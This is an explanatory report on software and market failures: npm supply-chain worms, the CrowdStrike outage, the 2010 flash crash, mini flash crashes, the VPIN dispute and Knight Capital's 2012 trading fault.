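The worm starts when a developer or an automated build server installs an infected package. It then searches the machine for tokens, which let a program log in without a password. If it finds one for npm, it adds itself to the packages the developer is allowed to publish and releases them as new versions. Anyone who installs one of those versions can pass the worm on.

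On 16 September, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency, put the number at over 500. GitHub, which runs npm, writes in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it learned of the worm on 14 September, removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads with known signs of infection. It prematurely credits these measures with preventing an endless stream of attacks.

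The attackers began uploading packages with a new version on a Friday in November, and nobody noticed until late on Sunday, according to CyberScoop. SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack* reports that this version erased the user's files if it could not spread further.

On 11 May 2026, attackers got into TanStack, a popular set of web programming tools, without first stealing a password. They planted files that the project's automatic build system would later reuse, according to Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The files lay dormant for eight hours, until a routine change triggered a build. The attackers' code then published 84 infected releases of 42 packages within six minutes.

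Outside researchers spotted the problem in about 20 minutes (InfoQ, 2026), and TanStack marked the bad releases as unsafe within the hour, according to Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*. This quick response covered only the first project. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 infected releases across 169 npm packages. The TanStack releases carried valid certificates of origin because the project's real build system had produced them.

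Cancelling a stolen token, a standard response, could make the damage worse. The worm checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's home directory if someone had cancelled it, so victims had to remove the worm first. The next day someone published the worm's source code, as Mirai's author had done with his. On 19 May an attack produced 639 infected releases in about an hour.

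Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that ChainDrop, a variant that appeared on 4 August, infected more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installs a month. The install figure reflects the packages' normal popularity, not how many people installed an infected version. In a separate analysis, Unit 42 (2026) detected the worm running in ten environments. The real total is probably higher because the company can see only some of the world's computers, but nobody has published a reliable count.

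These worms publish at machine speed, but each new infection has to wait for an installation. Defenders can also remove infected packages from a central registry. They had neither advantage against Slammer. On 8 October 2026, researchers caught an infected package about 11 minutes after its release, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Quieter attacks last longer. The same month, researchers found another npm worm in 42 GitHub repositories (online stores of a project's code), with traces going back to July. ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026) explains that the worm's files were too large for GitHub's code search to index.

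### Slowing updates down

GitHub (2026) describes several changes to make such attacks harder. Version 12 of the npm program no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user approves them. Maintainers can choose to require a second approval before a new release goes public. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's packages, now waits until a routine release is at least three days old before proposing it. It still proposes security patches immediately.

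The three-day wait reverses two decades of advice to update as quickly as possible. Waiting makes sense because these worms arrive as updates, and someone usually notices a conspicuous one within hours or days. But waiting works only if other people install the release sooner or inspect it in the meantime.

The old problem of patch delay has also returned. ChainDrop usually started through an installation script, which npm version 12 blocks by default. In its account of the attack, Microsoft advised developers to upgrade, but this protects only those who do. npm's new automatic scan for malicious code is also unreliable. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that four packages containing an exact copy of the 19 May worm passed the scan in September 2026. Checking files against a list of known worms should have caught them.

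### Attacks that come before the patch

Slammer's victims had six months to install the patch, but attackers now often strike before there is one. Google's threat researchers found that the first attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 but one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch.

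An average like this can mislead, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull it far below zero. It also leaves out the many flaws that nobody attacks. Of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2025, 29 percent came under attack on or before the day they were publicly listed, according to figures from the research firm VulnCheck cited by the security company SafeBreach (2026). For the other 71 percent, a fast enough patch could still have come before the first known attack.

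Most organisations are not that fast. SafeBreach also cites averages of about 55 days to repair serious flaws in networks and devices and 74 days in applications. These figures come from 2024 and from companies that sell security products, so they are rough, but they suggest slow patching is still common. Faster patching would prevent many attacks, but a worm that used a flaw nobody had yet reported could still infect machines whose owners install every patch on the day it comes out.

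### The CrowdStrike outage

Protection against an unknown attack has to reach machines very quickly, and sending out updates that fast is itself dangerous. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update was a small file describing new behaviour to look for. It made Falcon try to read a 21st input when only 20 existed, so the program read memory beyond the end of the list. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

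CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate, roughly forty times the number usually given for WannaCry. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. No attacker was involved. The file spread faster than most worms because CrowdStrike's servers were already connected to every customer's machine, so it did not have to search for targets. A flash worm avoids that search in a similar way, by using a target list prepared in advance.

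Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but many of the others kept crashing at startup before they could receive a correction. Staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a recovery key for the encrypted disk. CrowdStrike and its customers took about ten days to bring 99 percent of the Windows machines that ran Falcon back online.

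CrowdStrike had tested the file with a faulty automatic checker and then sent it to all customers at once. It now releases such files in stages. Since the affected machines crashed almost immediately, testing the file on a small group of computers for ten minutes would probably have exposed the error. But Slammer reached over 90 percent of its targets in ten minutes, so a defence against a worm that fast would have to go out without such a test.

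## What happened in the 2010 flash crash, and what stopped it?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a program was selling share index futures into a market with few buyers, and their price fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard that the futures exchange already had in place before the crash stopped all trading in those futures for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. The pause did not cover shares, and some of them kept falling for another two minutes or more, a few to one cent.

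The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which staff of two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published in September 2010. Its times are Eastern, but *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, wrongly labels them Central when quoting it.

### The sale that began at 2:32

Markets were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis, and some researchers later found that the flow of orders had shown signs of trouble hours before the crash. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 percent, and the buy orders in the order book for the E-mini, the futures contract on the S&P 500 index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

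At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, so the sale came to about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

Tying sales to trading volume is a common way to sell a large position without overwhelming buyers. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next, and if trading nearly stops, so does the program. The method assumes that high volume means many willing buyers.

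The trader picked this algorithm from a pull-down menu, according to the trade publication Financial Planning. Within the previous twelve months, the company had made a sale at least as large, using some manual trading and several algorithms based on price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. Nautilus, a science magazine, calls the 6 May order "basically unremarkable", but the regulators' staff found only two others as large in the E-mini in the preceding year.

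### How the selling sped up

High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs buy in one market and sell in another when the prices of nearly the same thing differ. While buying E-minis, they sold shares or units of SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. This spread the selling from the futures market to the share markets.

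By about 2:41 the high-frequency traders had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally carry. Over the next few minutes they sold about 2,000 of them. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the same period, mostly by buying and quickly reselling, and this volume made Waddell & Reed's program sell faster.

Suppose two firms sell the same 100 contracts back and forth 20 times in a minute. This adds 2,000 contracts to volume, so the program sells another 180 in the next minute, although no new buyer has arrived. The extra sales push the price down, the fast traders quickly resell what they just bought, and volume rises again.

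The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect. It was strongest in the 14 seconds between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9 percent rule, the program was supposed to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts in response to their trading alone. The E-mini fell 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds, and the remaining buy orders came to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

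The program's volume figures were accurate, unlike the pressure readings at Natanz, but volume was the wrong thing to measure. It kept rising while traders wanted to keep fewer and fewer contracts.

### The five-second pause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, had a safeguard called Stop Logic, designed to interrupt cascades of stop orders. Investors use stop orders to limit their losses by selling automatically once the price falls to a certain level. When buyers are scarce and many stop orders are waiting at nearby prices, each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

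*Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010), by the chief executive of the exchange's parent company, describes such a cascade under way at 2:45:28. A stop order for 150 contracts pushed the E-mini from 1,062 points down to 1,060.25. This set off more stop orders, which took it to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts then took it to 1,056, where there were still more stop orders. The whole fall, about half a percent, took five milliseconds and only about 400 contracts, worth roughly $21 million.

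Stop Logic pauses trading when the next stop orders would trade beyond a set distance, which was six points for the E-mini. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders at a stated price, but the exchange matched no trades and accepted no new market orders. It then reopened the contract with the same kind of auction it uses to set the opening price each trading day. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

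According to the regulators' staff, selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. The pause interrupted two feedback loops, in which stop orders triggered one another and fast traders passed contracts back and forth. It lasted five seconds, which is hardly long enough for a person to work out why a market has just fallen 5 percent, so programs probably placed most of the new orders.

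Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards. The E-mini recovered during those six minutes even though the program was selling more than twice as fast as before.

### Did the pause cause the recovery?

CME Group (2010), the exchange's parent company, credited the pause with a rally that "restored equilibrium in the equity markets that day". The company had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim. SEC and CFTC staff (2010) also noted in slides from May 2010 that the rebound began with the pause.

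Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) suggests a second possible cause. Public reports of SPY trades started to arrive late at about the time the crash began, so traders saw old prices mixed with new ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, as the rules required, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data, and returned when they could tell which prices were out of date.

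The labels appeared shortly after the pause, which makes their effects hard to separate. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations "preliminary and tenuous", and say the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. The late reports could also have been a symptom of very heavy trading, with no effect on anyone's decisions.

The pause probably ended the cascade of stop orders, because it began while the cascade was under way and more orders were waiting. The pause may also have brought the buyers back, but that is less certain.

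### Shares for a cent

Share trading had no equivalent of Stop Logic that covered every exchange. A market-wide halt existed, but at that time of day it required a 20 percent fall in the Dow, which had lost just under 10 percent.

At about 2:45, just before the E-mini's price began to recover, many trading firms' programs stopped buying and selling shares. The firms had designed them to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation before trading resumed. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much their firm had lost and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew from the market completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

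Human oversight worked as the firms had intended, and it made the crash in shares worse. Stopping to check is prudent for one firm, but when many firms stop at once, their customers have nobody to trade with. The exchange's pause in the E-mini had stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas the firms' own pauses mainly removed the traders who provided liquidity, while sell orders kept arriving, including stop orders from ordinary investors.

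Some of these orders traded at absurd prices because of "stub quotes". Firms required to offer prices at all times could comply by offering to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000, which they did not expect anyone to accept. Once the serious orders had gone, only these were left. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had traded at about $40 but sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini began to recover. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, fell from around $60 to $39.37. Apple traded at nearly $100,000 a share.

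The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a single share, but orders went to other exchanges that had not slowed down. Donohue says this is why prices kept falling. The times he gives are consistent with that explanation for Accenture and Procter & Gamble, but 3M, his third example, reached its lowest price almost five minutes before the New York exchange slowed trading in it.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level, though 98 percent of the shares traded in that period were within 10 percent of the 2:40 price. Most shares were back to reasonable prices by about 3:00, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop. The Dow had been down almost 1,000 points and closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

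### The cancelled trades

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 price. An investor who sold a $40 share for a cent therefore got it back, but one who sold it for $20 did not.

CME cancelled no trades in its index futures. A year later, CME's chief operating officer, Durkin, argued in the speech *Flash Crash Conference* that exchanges should correct the price of a mistaken trade where they can and let the trade stand. Traders often balance a purchase in one market with a sale in another. If an exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader is left with the sale and may lose heavily when prices recover.

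When deciding whether to keep trading during the crash, firms weighed, among other things, the risk that their trades would be cancelled. The power to undo bad trades afterwards therefore probably made it harder to find buyers during the crash. After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges proposed clearer rules on cancellation and, within weeks, introduced trading pauses for individual shares.

### The sell program or the fast traders?

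The regulators' staff concluded that a large automated sale had set off the crash in a market already under stress. The two commissions took no official position on this, and Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Varma (2010) complained in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that five months of work had produced impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

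The staff's figures support their view fairly well. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 more E-minis than they bought, while investors who were adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. Waddell & Reed's 35,000 contracts account for the whole gap. Without the program, these investors' buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same way, which is a large assumption in a crash.

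Nanex, a market data company, blamed high-frequency traders instead. It first suspected a burst of price quotes, and Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports its finding that quote traffic surged to saturation less than a millisecond before a large sale of E-minis at 2:42. Nanex then obtained data on Waddell & Reed's trades. Flood's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* quotes Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, defending the program: "Based on our data, this was actually a very good algorithm." He thought that it did respond to prices and that the collapse came from firms reselling contracts so quickly that liquidity dried up. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed both Waddell & Reed and the broker that handled the sale, and was confident in its description.

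The dispute is partly about whether the program waited for buyers or used up the orders already in the book. Nanex argued that the program never sent an order that would trade immediately. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers who also had data from Waddell & Reed, found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. If they are right, the program was using up orders in the book the whole time prices were falling.

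Durkin also defends the program by arguing that it sold more during the rally than during the decline. This does not rule out the program as a cause, because the same sale does more damage when there are fewer buyers. The program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause, and at the lowest point the book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts.

### What the fast traders did

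Kirilenko and colleagues had the best data on who traded, a confidential record of every E-mini transaction that identified the accounts on both sides. They picked out accounts that had traded heavily in the three days before the crash but never held large positions. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers, then looked at how both groups traded on 6 May.

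The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of Waddell & Reed's sale. Kyle, one of the paper's co-authors, concludes in a set of slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that high-frequency traders held too little to cause or prevent the crash. He adds that they cushioned the fall at first and made it worse when they sold.

The best-known finding of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper is that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices collapsed. The paper measured how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second. This relationship was the same as on the previous days for high-frequency traders, but different for market makers.

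This is a weaker defence of high-frequency traders than it sounds, because behaviour that did no harm on an ordinary day could add to a crash without changing. High-frequency traders normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, at least over a few seconds, while market makers tended to do the opposite. High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, and market makers kept what they had bought until after it. The data also left out orders that never traded, so they cannot show whether high-frequency traders withdrew offers to buy.

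The regulators' staff based part of the official account on an early version of the paper, so the paper is not an independent check on that account either.

### Broken arbitrage

In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen ask why the wider market did not absorb the sale. Normally, when heavy selling pushes the price of E-minis below that of SPY or the underlying shares, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell the others, which spreads the pressure over much larger markets. They think this link between markets broke down, so Waddell & Reed had to sell to the few buyers in the E-mini market, at great cost to itself.

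An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that prices for the same share on different exchanges stopped matching just before the crash. The shares where arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash. The article calls this evidence "suggestive". The order of events could have another explanation, since traders withdrawing from a share would have disrupted arbitrage in it and also made it more likely to crash.

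The official account differs on this point. Arbitrage firms told the regulators' staff that they were still buying E-minis and selling shares in the final minutes before the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues likewise found that traders who were probably arbitrageurs absorbed most of the gap between long-term selling and buying. Arbitrage may have been working, but too slowly or on too small a scale. That would fit the staff's suggestion that prices were moving too fast for arbitrageurs to buy enough.

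### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London. American prosecutors accused him of helping to cause the crash by "spoofing", which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders you intend to cancel. Sarao had paid a programmer to build software that did this with very large orders. He made more than $4 million on his best day, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

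He faced 22 charges. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016). He also admitted to the CFTC that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in jail, and prosecutors had asked for leniency because he helped them identify other offenders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

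Sarao admitted manipulating the market on the day of the crash, but that does not prove he caused it. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether he did, using records of the E-mini's order book timed to the millisecond. They found that sell orders built up well above the market price in the hour before the crash, as one would expect from his methods. But across a range of days, imbalances that far from the current price had little or no effect on subsequent price changes. They consider it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and they find the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

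They could not rule him out completely, because some trading programs might have been watching for orders far from the current price and might have driven other traders away when they reacted. Researchers cannot check this because they cannot see the code of the programs that were running that afternoon.

CME, the exchange, had missed Sarao's manipulation. Donohue reported in June 2010 that its review had found no evidence of illegal activity, and Durkin repeated this a year later. After Sarao's arrest, CME said it would look at any new information, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*.

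## Did smaller trading failures give warning of larger ones?

Small trading failures came before some of the large ones, but most of the small failures would have been little use as warnings. Between 2006 and 2011, there were about a dozen cases a day, on average, of an American share's price jumping or collapsing within 1.5 seconds, so traders could learn very little from one more. The clearest missed warnings came from inside Knight Capital, whose computers sent staff 97 emails about a software fault before the market opened on 1 August 2012. The fault then cost the firm more than $460 million.

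### Counting mini flash crashes

A mini flash crash is a flash crash in a single security that lasts seconds or less. Most researchers use a definition from Nanex, the market data company that disputed the official account of the 2010 crash. The price has to move at least ten times in a row in the same direction, up or down, by more than 0.8 percent in total, in under 1.5 seconds. For example, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that on 7 October 2008 shares in the investment bank Goldman Sachs fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered.

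Johnson and colleagues used this definition to find their 18,520 events. Six years contain about 1,500 trading days, so the average was about twelve events a day, which their phrase "more than one per trading day" greatly understates. The events came in bursts. Golub and colleagues counted 2,919 in October 2008 alone.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded shares. Of the 2021 events, 444 happened in American Airlines shares on one day, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on the price falling rushed to buy. The earlier studies covered many more shares, so these counts can't show whether mini flash crashes have become rarer since 2011.

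### Reacting programs or one large order?

Johnson and colleagues think the shortest events come from programs reacting to one another, with no people involved. Their evidence is the size of the price moves. Among events longer than a second, the sizes follow a power law, meaning each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Price changes over much longer periods follow this pattern too. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950, roughly where people become too slow to respond. In the journal version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), they call this a transition to an "all-machine phase".

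Johnson and colleagues explain the change with a model in which each trader has a few strategies and uses whichever has worked best recently. The strategies respond to the last *m* price moves, and there are 2^(*m*+1) of them. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, 100 active traders have only 16 strategies to choose from. Many will therefore all buy or all sell at the same moment, and the price jumps. The model produces the right kind of pattern, but the sizes of price moves can't show who was trading or why. They acknowledge that ruling out other explanations may require data on the identity of trades.

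Golub and colleagues instead blame the rules for routing orders between exchanges. American shares trade on many exchanges, and a regulation protects the best price on each, so a seller can't ignore a buyer on another exchange who is offering the best price in the market. But the rule doesn't protect the orders waiting behind that buyer.

Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50. The next buyers offer $49.50 on A and $49.99 on B. A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares at once can use an "intermarket sweep order" to sell 100 shares to each $50 buyer and send the other 800 to A. Those 800 shares sell at $49.50 or less, so the price falls by at least 1 percent even though B had buyers at $49.99.

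Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 events from four volatile months in 2008 and 2010. Sweep orders set off 68 percent of them. In another 5 percent, an exchange forwarded part of an ordinary order to satisfy the rule and filled the rest itself at worse prices. The remaining 28 percent fitted neither description.

Johnson and colleagues had argued that a quirk of regulation was unlikely to be the whole cause, because spikes were about as common as crashes. This is a good argument against blaming a rule that applies only to falling prices, but the order-routing rule applies to both buyers and sellers. High-frequency traders could still be partly responsible even if the routing explanation is right. Ordinary investors can't send sweep orders, and Golub and colleagues suspect that fast traders sent most of them, though their data don't identify the senders.

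*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) tested the two explanations on 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60 percent, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5 percent. In more than 40 percent, one order was enough to meet the 0.8 percent threshold. A person or a program could have placed such an order, so a mini flash crash can be too fast for people to stop even without feedback between programs. The study doesn't rule out that such feedback occurred in these events.

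Thin order books seem to contribute to these events, whoever sends the order. Henrichs and colleagues found that the spread between bid and ask widened beforehand. Most events came shortly after the market opened or after it closed, when fewer orders were waiting. The researchers suspect that cancelled orders leave gaps in the book and that the next market order moves the price across one.

### Aftershocks and the 2008 crisis

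If small events left lasting damage, a series of them could weaken a market enough to cause a large crash. The evidence for such damage is limited. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of prices had almost recovered after one trade, while about 30 percent had regained less than a fifth of the move after 50 trades. Henrichs and colleagues found that 50 to 100 trades usually settled whether a price would recover. Liquidity stayed low for longer. According to Golub and colleagues, the average spread more than doubled, from 0.24 to 0.58 percent of the price, and was still wide a minute later, when their measurements ended.

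Johnson and colleagues suggest a much larger effect, a possible hidden link between these events and the financial crisis of 2008. The ten shares with the most events were all issued by financial institutions. The researchers compare the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage that can appear before a piece breaks off.

The financial crisis probably caused most of the mini flash crashes, rather than the reverse, at least in the months when they were most common. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and there were almost three times as many mini flash crashes in October as in September. When traders are frightened, fewer are willing to buy or sell, so prices jump more easily, especially in the shares people are most worried about. Braun and colleagues found 124 mini flash crashes in Goldman Sachs shares in 2008 but only nine in Apple's. Goldman's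 order book had many empty price levels, while Apple's was densely filled.

### The base-rate problem

The 2006–2011 data include 18,520 small events and one market-wide flash crash, so the small events were hard to use as warnings. Even if a hundred of them had led up to the crash, a trader who treated every small event as a warning would have been wrong more than 99 percent of the time.

October 2008 had the biggest monthly burst of events in those six years but no flash crash, even though a burst should be a better signal than a single event. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (Levine, Hale and Floridi, 2017) lists five major flash crashes in American markets up to 2015, the first in May 2010.

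When an event is rare, most warnings from even a fairly accurate alarm can be false. Suppose an alarm goes off before 80 percent of flash crashes and on only 5 percent of other days. With five crashes in six years, or about 1,500 trading days, it would correctly predict four crashes and give about 75 false alarms, so only about one warning in 20 would be right.

Such a warning could still be useful if responding to it costs little. A trading firm could check its systems or trade in smaller amounts 79 times in six years without losing much money, but closing the market that often would cost much more.

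The large number of mini flash crashes is less of a problem for studying how crashes happen than for predicting when they will. Golub and colleagues used thousands of examples of the same weakness to argue, without relying on prediction, that regulators should act against abusive sweep orders and consider a ban.

### Thirteen events in three minutes

The best case that small events predict larger ones comes from the US government bond market. On 15 October 2014, bond prices rose sharply at 9:33 a.m. and came back down within twelve minutes. Five official bodies investigated and found no single cause and no clear link to the stock market's opening three minutes earlier.

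Levine and colleagues found thirteen mini flash crashes in shares during those three minutes. The same three minutes averaged 2.5 on the previous ten weekdays, and no three-minute period on those days had more than five. They think trading programs detected the instability and moved money into government bonds, which investors regard as safe. They accept that they can't prove causation, but conclude that the mini flash crashes were a warning sign of the larger crash and contributed to it.

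This seems too strong. Share trading was unusually heavy that morning, with about 730,000 trades in the three minutes, compared with an average of about 390,000 on the earlier days. After adjusting for the number of trades, mini flash crashes were only about 14 percent more frequent than on 8 October, when no flash crash followed. Levine and colleagues respond that the instability may have caused some of the extra trading. This is possible, since twelve of the thirteen events came in the first minute, but bad news could also have unsettled both markets at once.

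The researchers also started from a day when they knew a flash crash had happened. To show that bursts predict crashes, someone would have to find every similar burst over several years and count how many came before a crash. Anyone who noticed this burst at 9:31 would have had two minutes to decide what it meant.

### The dispute over VPIN

Three finance researchers, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, proposed a measure that might give much earlier warning. The measure, VPIN ("volume-synchronized probability of informed trading"), estimates how one-sided trading has become. When most orders come from one side, the traders who provide liquidity may be dealing with people who know something they don't, and may lose money and withdraw.

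To calculate VPIN, one divides trading into "buckets" of equal volume, about fifty on an average day. In each bucket, the imbalance is

|volume from buyers − volume from sellers| / total volume

where "from buyers" means that a buyer's order triggered the trade. If buyers triggered 7,000 of 10,000 contracts, the imbalance is 0.4. VPIN is the average over recent buckets.

VPIN's inventors said it gave a clear signal on 6 May 2010. According to their 2011 paper, it was in the top 10 percent of its past values by 11:55 a.m., in the top 5 percent by 1:08 p.m., and at the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sale began. López de Prado told the press that VPIN would be "much more effective than a circuit breaker" (quoted in Andersen and Bondarenko, *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*).

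Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, tried to reproduce these results and found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they report that one version of VPIN was high at 2:30 p.m. on the day of the crash, but had been higher on 26 of the roughly 600 earlier days in their data. A newer version had been higher on 49 of those days.

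They also point out that a reading in the top 1 percent is less rare than it sounds. With fifty readings a day, the top 1 percent can be spread over many different days. In their data, such readings occurred on about eight days a year. Easley and his co-authors had suggested, as an example, halting the market whenever VPIN entered its top 10 percent. By Andersen and Bondarenko's figures, that would have happened on about 16 percent of days, or some 40 days a year.

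Another objection is that the newer version of VPIN rises automatically when prices move sharply. Trading records often don't show whether the buyer or the seller triggered a trade, so this version estimates it from price changes. If the price rises sharply during a minute, it counts nearly all the trades in that minute as buying. Since volatile periods tend to last, a VPIN pushed up by large price moves will usually be followed by more volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN added nothing to a forecast that already used current volatility. A simple comparison of the VIX, an index of expected volatility, with its average over the previous month gave an earlier signal than VPIN on the day of the crash.

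Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate", and that independent research supports VPIN. The critics answer that they tested both versions of the methodology, and that the supporting studies show only that VPIN is correlated with later volatility, which nobody denies. The disagreement is about whether a warning measure has to beat simpler ones. It should, if the claim is that it would have given people a warning they didn't already have, because traders on 6 May could already see that the market was nervous.

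### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Precursors are easy to pick out after a crash. They are useful warnings only if someone had reason to take them seriously at the time and the power to act on them. Traders had little reason to take mini flash crashes seriously, and no one was in charge of the whole market. Knight Capital did have the power to act, because it controlled its own computers.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account of its failure. Knight accepted the order in a settlement without admitting or denying most of the findings. The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg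 once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. But a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work, so the switch still activated Power Peg on that server.

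When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server began sending orders and didn't stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million and brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). *Deployment Corrections* puts the loss at $440 million.

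The emails had started at about 8:01, when orders for trading before the official opening ran into the same fault. They went to a group of Knight staff and named the program and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to act, twice as long as the failure lasted. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The wording probably wouldn't have alarmed many people, since it reported that a function nobody had used for nine years was disabled. To recognize the problem, a reader had to know that Power Peg should no longer have been there. The SEC's order doesn't give the number of such emails on a normal morning, so it is hard to judge how much 97 would have stood out.

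The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the failure by including the messages in its routine monitoring or by having a second technician check the installation. Both conclusions seem right. Knight could have taken the server offline if someone responsible for investigating the messages had understood them.

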